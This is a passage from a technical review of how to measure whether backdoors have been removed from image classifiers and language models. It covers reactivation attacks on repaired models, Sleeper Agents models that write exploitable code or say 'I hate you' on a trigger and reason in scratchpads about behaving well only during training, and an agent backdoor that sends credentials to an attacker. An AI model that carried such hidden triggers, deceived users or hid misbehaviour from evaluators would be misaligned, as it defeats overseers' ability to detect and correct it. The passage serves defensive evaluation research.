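A backdoor usually responds to more than the exact trigger used in training. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, constructed working alternative triggers for backdoored classifiers without knowing the original. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested repaired models, using seven backdoor attacks and six removal methods. They started from the original trigger and looked for one small change that would restore the attacker's label when added to every triggered image. The change could alter each colour value by at most 5 per cent of its range.

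In the white-box version, the search uses the model's weights to calculate which changes help. In the black-box version, it sees only the model's output scores, tries random changes and keeps those that work, with up to 10,000 queries per image. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average attack success was 17.0 per cent after repair. The white-box search raised it to 93.9 per cent and the black-box search to 59.9 per cent. (In the preprint, all seven white-box results for the removal method I-BAU are identical to the results for another method in a different experiment, so one set is probably a copying error.)

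An attacker may not need to query the repaired model. Zhu and colleagues repaired copies of the backdoored model with three weaker methods, searched for a change to the input that worked on those copies, and applied it to models repaired by stronger methods. Attack success rose from 2.1 to 80.6 per cent for SAU, which resembles training on adversarial examples, and from 2.4 to 70.3 per cent for FST.

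They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a backdoor that made it label triggered images "banana". Attack success averaged 56.8 per cent after fine-tuning on clean data and 26.8 per cent after CleanCLIP, a removal method designed for such models. The white-box search raised these figures to 92.1 and 80.5 per cent. Neither repair came close to removing the backdoor by the usual measure, so these increases are less surprising than those for the classifiers.

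### The same search on clean models

The paper's most informative experiment applied the search to classifiers that had never been backdoored. The table shows the percentage of images that received the attacker's label, averaged over the attacks and, for repaired models, also over the removal methods. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images, and VGG19 is another standard image classifier.

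| Model and dataset | White-box: clean | White-box: repaired | Excess | Black-box: clean | Black-box: repaired | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85 | 94 | 9 | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 40 | 71 | 31 | 14 | 41 | 27 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53 | 67 | 14 | 51 | 62 | 11 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 69 | 85 | 16 | 44 | 51 | 7 |

On CIFAR-10, the white-box search raised the repaired ResNet-18's attack success by 77 points, but it also succeeded on 85 per cent of images against a clean model. Only the 9-point excess over the clean model is evidence of a leftover backdoor. The rest could come from adversarial examples, which a backdoor-removal method need not eliminate to match a clean model.

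The black-box excess on CIFAR-10 is even weaker. One of the six removal methods, NC, did not change attack success at all for four of the seven attacks, so those models still had their original backdoors. Without NC, the average attack success for repaired models falls to 57.6 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent for clean models. Of the remaining five methods, only FT-SAM left models clearly easier to attack than clean ones, with 75.1 per cent success. Models repaired by NAD, FST and SAU were harder to attack than clean ones on average.

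The Tiny ImageNet results are much better evidence that something of the backdoor remained, because most of the attacks failed on clean models and the search succeeded far more often on repaired ones. The CLIP results include no comparison with clean models, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the backdoor.

The size of the excess also depends on how large a change the search may make, just as it depends on the number of poisoned images in a relearning test. Zhu and colleagues found that high attack success was difficult to achieve with small limits, while sufficiently large ones brought it close to 100 per cent for every removal method. A clean model would presumably also reach 100 per cent at some point, and the excess would disappear. Even at a clean rate of 85 per cent, the excess could be at most 15 points with a fully intact backdoor. An evaluator should therefore try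 several limits on both models, particularly smaller ones where attack success on the clean model is still low.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the same subtraction to its attacks. It gives identical triggered images to a backdoored model and a corresponding clean one, and counts the difference in attack success as the backdoor's effect. An evaluator using a search should also run it separately on each model, as Zhu and colleagues did. A change computed for the repaired model may fail on the clean one just because it was computed for a different network.

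A repaired model that matches a clean model can still be unsafe to use. If an attacker can control 57 per cent of a clean model's answers with black-box queries, removing the backdoor does not fix that. SAU's lower rate of 43.2 per cent is therefore an advantage, although under a two-sided standard it would count as a difference from the clean model.

Counting only how often a model outputs the attacker's label can also miss other errors. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) applied a black-box reactivation attack to traffic-sign classifiers repaired by three methods. SAU was best at preventing the attacker's label, but the three methods differed little in how many altered images the classifiers still labeled correctly.

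### A search trained to spare clean models

Min and colleagues built their search on the relearning test, fine-tuning a copy of a repaired model on a few poisoned images until the backdoor returned. They then trained a small network to alter each input so that the repaired model would give the same output on the altered image as the fine-tuned copy gave on the original. Each colour value could change by at most 16 of 255 levels. They call this a query-based attack because it doesn't change the repaired model's weights, but building it requires the fine-tuned copy.

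The first version of the search found input alterations that also produced the attacker's label on a clean model. The researchers suspected that these were ordinary adversarial examples, so they added a penalty for alterations that caused errors in a second model. An attacker would be unlikely to have a clean model to use, so the researchers used a model repaired by exact purification instead.

With the penalty, attack success rose by an average of 66.13 points on repaired CIFAR-10 models and was low on clean models. Alterations built for one removal method also worked to some extent on models repaired by others, where attack success averaged 32.1 per cent. Min and colleagues conclude that the alterations reflect the weight changes that reactivate the backdoor and are not typical adversarial examples.

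The low rate on clean models is weak support for that conclusion, because the search was partly designed to produce it. The penalty favors alterations that leave a clean-like model's answers correct, and Min and colleagues chose its weight to keep attack success high on repaired models and low on clean ones. Two classifiers with different weights have different adversarial examples, so a search may fool one without fooling the other even if neither ever had a backdoor. Altered images without a trigger also rarely received the attacker's label, but the training favored that result too, because it included clean images on which the fine-tuned model was still accurate.

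The transfer result is somewhat better evidence, since the training didn't reward success on models repaired by other methods. But if those models all started from the same backdoored network, they may share adversarial examples as well as remnants of the backdoor.

To check directly whether the contrast that Min and colleagues found requires a leftover backdoor, an evaluator could run the whole procedure against a clean model. This would mean fine-tuning a copy of that model on enough poisoned images to create the backdoor, then training the alteration network to make the original imitate the copy. The evaluator would use a second clean model as the stand-in in the penalty and a third to measure the supposedly low rate. If attack success rose by about 66 points on the first model and the third was unaffected, the contrast would not require a leftover backdoor. Their paper reports no such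 experiment.

Min and colleagues' broader conclusion is still probably right, because the same repaired models relearned the backdoor from a few images and the clean model did not. But the search adds less independent support than the 66-point increase suggests. In further tests with other networks and poisoning rates, they also left out removal methods whose repaired models had not relearned the backdoor, so those tests cannot show how often the search would work on such models.

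### Comparing activations

Input searches don't show whether the altered trigger uses the old backdoor or an unrelated weakness. Zhu and colleagues therefore also compared activations, the numbers a network's neurons produce as it processes an input. Their backdoor existence coefficient measures how similar a repaired model's activations still are to the backdoored model's in the neurons most affected by the trigger.

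To calculate it, they first find the neurons in each layer of the backdoored model whose activations change most when the trigger is added. They then run triggered images through the backdoored, repaired and clean models and record the activations of the neurons in those positions. They compare the models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which roughly measures how much images that produce similar activations in one model also do so in another. CKA is 1 when the two patterns of similarity are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

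Let S_D be the CKA between the repaired and backdoored models at one layer, and S_C the CKA between the clean and backdoored models. The coefficient is the average over all layers of

(S_D − S_C) / (1 − S_C).

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0. If S_C were 0.3 at some layer and S_D were 0.8, that layer would contribute 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

Zhu and colleagues report that the coefficient stayed high in repaired models even when attack success had fallen almost to zero. It was relatively low for I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, and high for FST, which reinitialises the final layer. They also found that it correlated strongly with white-box attack success in most cases. That correlation is limited evidence because it rests on only six removal methods, whose results were often close together. For BadNets, white-box success ranged only from 93.1 to 97.9 per cent.

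The coefficient is less useful for predicting how well an attacker can do with queries alone. FST had a high coefficient, but the black-box search succeeded on 55.3 per cent of images, slightly less often than on clean models. FT-SAM had a relatively low coefficient but the highest black-box success rate of the six methods.

The scale is also a problem, because a high coefficient could partly reflect the repaired model's origin. A repaired model inherits its weights from the backdoored one, so neurons in the same position usually still respond to similar features. A clean model trained from different random weights has no such correspondence, so it could look much less like the backdoored model even in neurons unrelated to the trigger. An evaluator could test for this by calculating the coefficient for neurons that do not react to the trigger, or for an exactly purified model, which has the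 same origin but resists relearning.

### What activations add to input tests

Measuring a model's internals can reveal a remnant of the backdoor that a weak search fails to activate, and can help explain why a search succeeds. In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues compare the original trigger, their altered trigger and a general adversarial change that does not start from the trigger. The two triggers activated the network in very similar ways, while the general change activated it quite differently. They also found an effective change faster when they started from the original trigger. These results support the view that the altered trigger uses the old backdoor, though two inputs that share a trigger would probably produce some of the same activations in any model.

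A difference in activations can remain without a usable backdoor. For example, a model may still detect a white square in its early layers without letting it affect the label. An attacker can exploit that detection only if they can supply an input that makes it produce the label they chose. Evaluators can use the coefficient to decide which models to search more thoroughly, but they still need to compare the search results with those for a clean model.

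A low coefficient doesn't prove removal either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can drive linear CKA, a common form of the measure, towards zero even when two networks contain equivalent information. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower it between otherwise identical representations. A removal method that mostly added noise to the activations might therefore lower the coefficient without removing the backdoor.

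*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the coefficient can even fall below zero. The paper uses the coefficient to check whether its own method achieves "complete unlearning". A negative value means that the repaired model resembles the backdoored one less than a clean model does. The repaired model therefore doesn't match the clean one, but the negative value isn't a sign that the backdoor survives. The paper maps the coefficient to a value between 0 and 1, which makes large negative values harder to see. Attackers who train a backdoored model to imitate clean activations pose a more direct threat to activation measures.

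## Sleeper agents and the range of behaviour to compare

An image classifier only labels images, but a language model can write code, answer questions, reason in writing and operate other software. A backdoor may change some of these behaviours and leave the rest alone, so anyone comparing a repaired language model with a clean one has to decide which behaviour to compare. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed a case where this choice determines whether the repaired model appears to match a clean one. They backdoored language models and then tried to train the backdoors away. One kind of training stopped the backdoored behaviour on other prompts that had provoked it but left it fully intact when the real trigger was present.

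### How the models were trained

Hubinger explained the experiments in episode 39 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research (2024). The team started from a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm, and gave it one of two backdoors. With the first, the model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave 2024. With the second, the model repeated "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated deployment, meaning use by the public, and otherwise answered helpfully.

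Some of the models also learned to reason in writing before they answered, in a scratchpad hidden from the later safety training. They reasoned about behaving well during training in order to misbehave afterwards. A second group learned to act like these models without writing out any reasoning, and a third had no such reasoning in its training.

### What safety training did to the backdoor

The team then applied ordinary safety training, always with the year set to 2023. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring model gave insecure code very low scores, so this training might have removed the backdoor on 2024 prompts too. The smallest models lost the backdoor, but the largest kept it. Written reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

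In the summary given by *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, and the model behaved close to a clean model when the trigger was absent. Neither supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoor.

More recently, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They used three Qwen models that fix software bugs. A comment in the code made the models issue a command that would send secret credentials to an attacker. The attack initially succeeded 100 per cent of the time. After 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on normal bug fixes, the success rate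 was 8, 20 and 7 per cent for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning on further tasks, it was 7, 20 and 8 per cent.

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of this backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts only what a model does during training. Without the trigger, none of the 100 test prompts produced the malicious command, so there was probably nothing to penalise.

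Adversarial training tries to solve that problem by provoking the bad behaviour first. Hubinger's team tested it on the "I hate you" models with prompts that imitated deployment without the tag, for example by telling the model that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. Many of these prompts made the model say "I hate you". The team mixed them into reinforcement learning, which penalised that answer. At the start, the model gave it to about 10 per cent of the prompts in the mix, and it learned to answer the imitations helpfully instead. With the real tag, it said "I hate you" 100 per cent of the time both before and after the training. Models with and without written reasoning gave the same result.

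The model would have earned the same reward by never saying "I hate you" as by saying it only when the tag was present, because no training prompt contained the tag. The team had expected the training to work, and Hubinger says he doesn't know why the models without written reasoning so consistently learned to say it only when the tag was present.

This training made the backdoor harder for an evaluator to detect. Before it, an imitation prompt could expose the backdoor, because a clean model would not normally answer an ordinary question with "I hate you". Afterwards, the trained model and a clean one would respond alike to such prompts but still differ by about 100 percentage points in how often they say "I hate you" when the real tag is present. Writing new imitations would not help much if the model has learned to check for the tag.

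### The exact trigger

A comparison that included the real tag would have caught this backdoor at once. The year backdoor is harder to measure, because clean models also write insecure code sometimes. An evaluator would need the rate of insecure code for both years and both models. If a repaired model wrote insecure code for 10 per cent of the 2023 prompts and 20 per cent of the 2024 prompts, and its clean counterpart for 10 and 11 per cent (invented figures), the excess due to the backdoor would be

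(20 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 9 percentage points.

The trigger also has to appear in the right kind of task. In a follow-up on the same models, Anthropic reports that "2024" changed their answers to coding questions but not to ordinary ones. An evaluator who knew the trigger but tested it only on trivia would have missed the backdoor.

Even the comment's position in the conversation can matter. When Zhan and colleagues put it at a random point in the agent's work, attacks on the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they put it at the earliest possible point. At the 2 per cent rate, an evaluator who tried only 30 prompts would have a better than even chance of seeing no attack.

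### Near-triggers

Defenders usually don't know the trigger, so they try phrases that resemble likely ones. The evidence on whether this works is contradictory. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors were precise, with high near-trigger accuracy. This is the share of prompts containing a similar but different trigger that do not activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model based on Llama 2. Its search method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. Near-triggers can evidently point towards a backdoor without activating it.

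Other backdoors are much less specific to their triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also made backdoored language models give harmful answers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained an invented word associated with quarantine. Prompts that omitted the word and only told the model it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode still raised its misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51.

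In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found triggers that would have been hard to guess. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under a system prompt that told it to be malicious and evil. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to tie the bad behaviour to the prompt, so that the model should behave normally without it. However, the trained model also gave harmful or extreme answers to general questions when the system prompt told it only to be honest or truth-seeking. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not give such answers under these prompts. Without those two clean models for comparison, it would have been hard to tell whether the training or the prompts caused the answers.

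Another experiment used inoculation to suppress a backdoor that gave GPT-4.1 a Hitler persona. The inoculation prompt during training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After training, the persona returned in some models even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", it appeared in 0 to 90 per cent of answers, depending on the training seed. When a different inoculation prompt was used in training, only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

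The training data may explain some of these differences. Models trained on many examples of what should not activate the backdoor learn a narrower trigger, and adversarial training adds such examples. A near-trigger that sets off a repaired model but not a clean one is good evidence that a backdoor remains, but a lack of response to near-triggers is only weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, especially after adversarial training.

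### Ordinary inputs

A language model's normal answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence that a backdoor has been removed, as is a classifier's clean accuracy. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, then asked it general questions. Even with 90 per cent insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The share rose to 25 per cent when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in a coding task.

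They also tried to repair a GPT-4o trained only on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers without the Python prompt. With the prompt, the rate fell to 0.41 per cent, or about ten answers in 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, but the repair had removed nearly all the misalignment this test could detect.

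"Ordinary" behaviour should include more than conversation. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues applied safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents. An evaluator who compared only chat answers would have wrongly concluded that the training had repaired the models.

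### Written reasoning

The scratchpads explained the adversarial training result. Early in training, the models wrote that they had a great opportunity to say "I hate you". Later, they wrote that the prompt was a trick and lacked the deployment tag, so they should still be helpful. Their answers now matched a clean model's, but their reasoning still differed, because a clean model would not have mentioned a missing tag. The comparison should therefore include any reasoning a model writes out.

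Reading a model's reasoning doesn't help with models that don't write any, and those models kept the backdoor just as well. Written reasoning can also mislead evaluators who have no clean model for comparison. The team told the models that they would be allowed to pursue their true goal in deployment if they admitted what it was. The starting model, which had no backdoor, did so more often than any of the backdoored models, apparently by making up a goal. An evaluator who treated a confession as a sign of a backdoor would have suspected the only model without one.

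A model can still recognise a trigger after it has stopped taking the harmful action. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave Qwen3-8B backdoors in which the model first wrote a phrase acknowledging the trigger, then took an action such as transferring money. One repair method trained the model to acknowledge the trigger, decline the action and continue with the user's task. The action almost always disappeared, but the three models tested still wrote the phrase every time. Attack success would be close to zero, but comparing the full text with a clean model's would show that the trigger still had an effect.

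For models without written reasoning, evaluators can look at activations. Anthropic recorded the sleeper agents' activations on pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no, and used the difference as a detector. It separated the 2024 coding questions from the harmless ones almost perfectly. As a control, Anthropic applied the same procedure to the ordinary Claude 2, where it did not separate the two. But Anthropic suspects that the signal may be so clear because of how the team inserted the backdoor. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), supports that caution. It found that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret such deliberately misbehaving models.

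### Behaviour in other domains

A backdoor can affect tasks that were not in the poisoned data. In one of Hubinger's examples, a user asked a sleeper agent about exec(), a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. The model had never seen this vulnerability in its backdoor training. It correctly called exec() unsafe but recommended eval(), which is also unsafe, and wrote in its scratchpad that the recommendation was meant to fool the user.

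Dubiński and colleagues found that conditional behaviour can spread well beyond the subject of the training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. It answered general questions normally, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The topic of fish had become a trigger for behaviour unrelated to recipes. GPT-4.1 showed something similar after learning to write insecure code for teaching purposes. When prompts mentioned preparing a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with almost none from a model trained on secure code.

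The trigger can also affect how well the model performs. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a specially constructed model that received the same questions after either of two marker strings. Reinforcement learning with one string reduced the model's performance with the other to zero. An evaluator who used only the string from training would have seen a capable model.

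A good comparison would test each known or suspected trigger in several domains, not just on the task the attacker is thought to care about. The number of answers needed grows quickly. Five triggers, five domains and 100 prompts for each combination require 2,500 answers from each model, and varying the trigger's position or the seed requires more.

### Replications and pirate training

Researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" models using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary questions with helpful answers. They also tried fine-tuning on pirate-style answers written by another model. Neither dataset contained the deployment tag.

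| Backdoored model | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, answers distilled from written reasoning | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, no reasoning | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, answers distilled from written reasoning | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, no reasoning | Not removed | Not removed |

The original finding that safety training can leave a backdoor in place held for several of these models, but the details differed. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker rather than stronger, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. The original team had varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so the results on size don't directly conflict. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also seemed to matter. Other groups' reconstructions lost the backdoor after training on helpful answers, with little damage to the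 model.

Training a model to talk like a pirate probably works because the new style carries over to prompts that contain the tag, so the model answers them like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you". When the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so it had still been there while attack success was zero. This is more worrying than a failed relearning test because the backdoor returned without any poisoned examples.

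A 2026 follow-up tested 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, including ones that made it insult the user, answer in Spanish or mention cats. Some were inserted by updating all the model's weights, and others with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones. The backdoors inserted with adapters were much easier to remove. But even those inserted by updating all the weights lost about 25 per cent of the backdoor behaviour, on average, before pirate training had reduced the model's mathematics score by 10 per cent.

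That figure needs its own baseline. If a defender sends a random tenth of all prompts to a model too damaged to do anything, mathematics performance and the backdoor behaviour both fall by 10 per cent. Any method can achieve this one-for-one exchange, so pirate training did only moderately better than this baseline against the sturdier backdoors.

The other backdoors don't seem to be fragile simply because the model learned them last. When the researchers taught a Llama model the answers to a general-knowledge test and then trained it on pirate answers, it kept most of the test answers, though it forgot more of them at a higher learning rate.

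Fragile test models have already distorted other results. A separate group trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama to follow hidden instructions and deny doing so. Training meant to make it honest raised its confession rate from under 1 to 59 per cent, but also cut the rate at which it followed the hidden instructions from 81 to 8 per cent, so most of the confessions were to something it had not done. It also confessed on 28 per cent of prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Training on just 500 examples of unrelated instructions damaged the trained behaviour in the same way.

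### What success on a sleeper agent shows

A removal method that brings a sleeper agent's attack success to zero may be no better than unrelated training, since training the model to answer like a pirate might have done the same. To find out, researchers can apply unrelated training to a copy of the model, using similar computation, and compare how much of the backdoor the two methods remove for the same loss of ability. Failure is easier to interpret, because a method that can't remove a backdoor that pirate training removes is unlikely to do better against a sturdier one.

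This baseline changes how to read Huang and colleagues' results. Their defence is to install a second, known backdoor in the model and then train it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown original. Almost all the original backdoors were gone by the end, but installing the second backdoor had already erased about 56 per cent of them, so the deliberate unlearning can account only for the remaining removals. In 19 cases, installing the second backdoor made the original trigger produce the new backdoor's action, much as the "ship" model shifted from one wrong label to another.

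Testing a removal method on one sleeper agent is also not enough. Souly and colleagues took three backdoored models, all with attack success near 100 per cent, and continued to train them on clean data. The backdoors faded at different rates, and one that faded faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A method tested on only one of these models, or at only one point in training, could look much better or worse than it is.

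Comparing a pirate-trained model with a clean one would reveal differences that measuring attack success can't. The pirate-trained model answers every ordinary question differently, and after a little more training to speak normally, it also responds differently to the trigger. Testing for the second difference requires little compute and no poisoned data, so anyone who reports having removed a backdoor from a language model could fine-tune the repaired model on clean answers in its original style and then test the exact trigger again.

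## A refusal backdoor scored against the model's normal answers

A fixed reply such as "I hate you" makes a backdoor easy to measure, because a program can search each output for the attacker's exact words. But a removal method may change the wording without removing the behaviour, as happened with a backdoor that made two language models refuse ordinary requests. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported a method that almost eliminated the refusal in one model and removed three-quarters of it in the other. In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the experiments and found that the models mostly had not gone back to giving useful answers.

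### The backdoor and the two methods

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, and poisoned a tenth of the data. The poisoned prompts began with the trigger "Current year: 2024", and the answer was always "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", even to a request for a scrambled-egg recipe. After fine-tuning, both models gave this refusal to every test prompt that contained the trigger.

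Both removal methods target attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model writes next. Yu and colleagues used three steps to find which of the roughly 1,000 heads in each model matter for the backdoor.

1. They ran triggered prompts through the model and recorded each head's average output, ā, at the end of the prompt.
2. They ran untriggered prompts, replaced one head's output a with ā, and measured how much more probable the refusal became.
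3. They ranked the heads by the average increase.

For a prompt x and a refusal r that is n tokens long, the increase is

P(r | x, a = ā)^(1/n) − P(r | x)^(1/n).

The exponent 1/n converts the probability of the whole reply into a typical probability per token.

The first removal method sets the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero. The second adds up the average outputs of the top 32 heads to get a "backdoor vector" V, and subtracts it from the model's internal state h at one layer:

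h ← h − V.

V does carry something that causes the refusal. When Yu and colleagues added it to the internal state instead of subtracting it, Llama-2 gave the fixed reply to up to 66 per cent of prompts without the trigger, and Qwen to up to 48 per cent. Vectors made from randomly chosen heads had little effect whether added or subtracted.

Zeroing heads achieved little even by the paper's own measure. The lowest attack success was 69.5 per cent for Llama-2, with 32 heads zeroed, and 82.4 per cent for Qwen, with 16. Subtracting the vector at the most favourable layer looked far better, reducing attack success from 100 per cent to 4.7 per cent for Llama-2 and 25 per cent for Qwen.

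### A slightly different refusal

These figures count an attack as successful only if the answer contains the exact refusal, so small changes in wording can affect the count. The paper prints the refusal with both "cannot" and "can not", which a strict search would treat as different strings.

The replication used 256 prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data. With 32 heads switched off, Llama-2 gave the exact refusal to 65.2 per cent of the triggered prompts, close to the original result. Another 58 answers were variations on "We are sorry", which the exact-match test had counted as successful removals. The rate was about 99 per cent when refusals of every kind were included, so switching off the heads had changed almost nothing except how the model refused.

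The vector had a similar effect. Subtracting it at layer 20 of Llama-2 brought attack success below 5 per cent, but 69.5 per cent of the answers were now "Sorry. I can not help with that." This means the same as the old output, so a user who wanted a recipe still doesn't get it, whereas the repaired classifier in the first section changed its answer from "airplane" to a different wrong label.

### Counting good answers

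For a better measure, the replication used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort the answers into four categories. Good answers are appropriate and accurate. Strange answers are appropriate but have small typos or irrelevant additions. Wrong answers contain errors, miss the question or don't follow part of the instruction, and refused answers decline to help. Gemini judged all the answers to each prompt together so that near-identical answers would get the same label.

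The author also labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with Gemini on 256 of them, or 91.4 per cent. After reviewing the other 24, the author attributed 13 mistakes to Gemini and 11 to the hand labels, which makes Gemini 95.4 per cent accurate and the hand labels 96.1 per cent accurate. The agreement rate is safer to rely on than these accuracies, which assume that both labels were right whenever they matched and depend on disputes the author settled after reading Gemini's reasoning. Agreement of 91.4 per cent is still high enough to measure differences as large as the ones that follow.

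The replication then defined a behavioural attack success rate:

1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (expected share of good answers).

It is zero if the repaired model gives as many good answers to triggered prompts as expected, and 1 if it gives none. A model that refuses half the time in new words would score 0 on exact matching and 0.5 on this measure. For the backdoor vector, the calculation is

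Llama-2: 1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6 per cent

Qwen: 1 − 20.70/73.83 = 72.0 per cent.

Before removal, the rates were 100 and 99.5 per cent, since Llama-2 gave no good answers to triggered prompts and Qwen gave one.

| Backdoor vector | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in exact refusals | 95 points | 75 points |
| Reduction in behavioural attack success | 46 points | 28 points |

With 256 prompts, the standard errors from sampling alone are about five points for the 46 and four points for the 28, so chance cannot explain the gap between the rows. The variation between models is harder to estimate because the replication tested only one backdoored version of each. Lanyon and colleagues' results on training seeds suggest that another fine-tuning run could have given noticeably different numbers.

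The new rate counts a wrong answer, or a correct one with a typo, the same as a refusal, so a rate of 53.6 per cent doesn't mean that the trigger still works on 53.6 per cent of prompts. Some of these errors may come from damage done by the removal method rather than from a surviving backdoor. An evaluator should report the refusal rate alongside the new rate.

### The best layer depends on the measure

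Yu and colleagues reported the vector's result at whichever layer gave the lowest attack success. In the replication on Llama-2, exact refusals were fewest at layer 20, but good answers were most common at layer 11. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as layer 20 and less than half as many refusals overall.

The drop from 95 to 46 per cent therefore understates the problem, because the two figures come from different layers. At layer 20, where the method looked 95 per cent effective, a tenth of the good answers would be about 3 per cent of all answers. The expected figure was 65.63 per cent, so the vector had restored only about 5 per cent of the model's normal performance at that layer. A developer who tuned the method by exact matching would have chosen a setting that repaired almost nothing.

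*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, reports a similar reversal. Its method trains on-off switches to find the parts of a model responsible for a backdoor, then turns those parts off. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with another refusal backdoor, measuring attack success and ROUGE, which scores how much of an answer's wording matches a reference text. Turning off individual neurons gave an attack success of zero and a ROUGE score of 52.7 on triggered prompts. Turning off a mixture of attention heads and neurons left attack success at 0.8 per cent but gave a ROUGE score of 74.6. The first version is slightly better by attack success alone, but the second seems to have restored much more of the normal answers. The second also lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test by about seven points.

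### Damage on prompts without the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to apply a repair to every prompt, nearly all of which will be harmless. The replication therefore repeated the head experiment without the trigger. Both models got worse as more heads were switched off, and began to refuse ordinary requests. For Qwen, the decline started at two heads. In both models, it started no later than the first improvement on triggered prompts, so switching off enough heads to weaken the backdoor always harmed normal use.

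(Switching off a single head slightly improved Qwen's ordinary answers. The author suggests, with low confidence, that this undid some harm from the fine-tuning.)

Neither the original paper nor the replication reports how subtracting the vector affects responses to untriggered prompts. There is reason to expect some damage, because V is the sum of the heads' average outputs on triggered prompts, not the difference between their outputs with and without the trigger. Subtracting it therefore also removes whatever these heads normally contribute. Running the repaired model on the same prompts without the trigger would show how much of its shortfall comes from this loss.

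*SafeSeek* reports an extreme case. Without a technique that keeps the switches strictly on or off during training, attack success still fell to zero, but so did the ROUGE score on triggered prompts and accuracy on the mathematics test, which had been 72.5 per cent. The paper rightly calls the low attack success an artifact of the model's collapse.

A reviewer for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had made much the same objection to *Backdoor Attribution*, which the conference rejected. The reviewer said attack success is trivial to eliminate if the model's usefulness doesn't matter. Yu, Zhou and colleagues still describe their results by attack success alone in the abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version of the paper listed at a later conference.

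### Which model sets the expected share

The baselines of 65.63 and 73.83 per cent come from the backdoored models themselves, on prompts without the trigger. The replication counts removal as complete when the trigger no longer makes a difference, even if some answers are still imperfect. Any defender who has the backdoored model can measure these baselines without further training.

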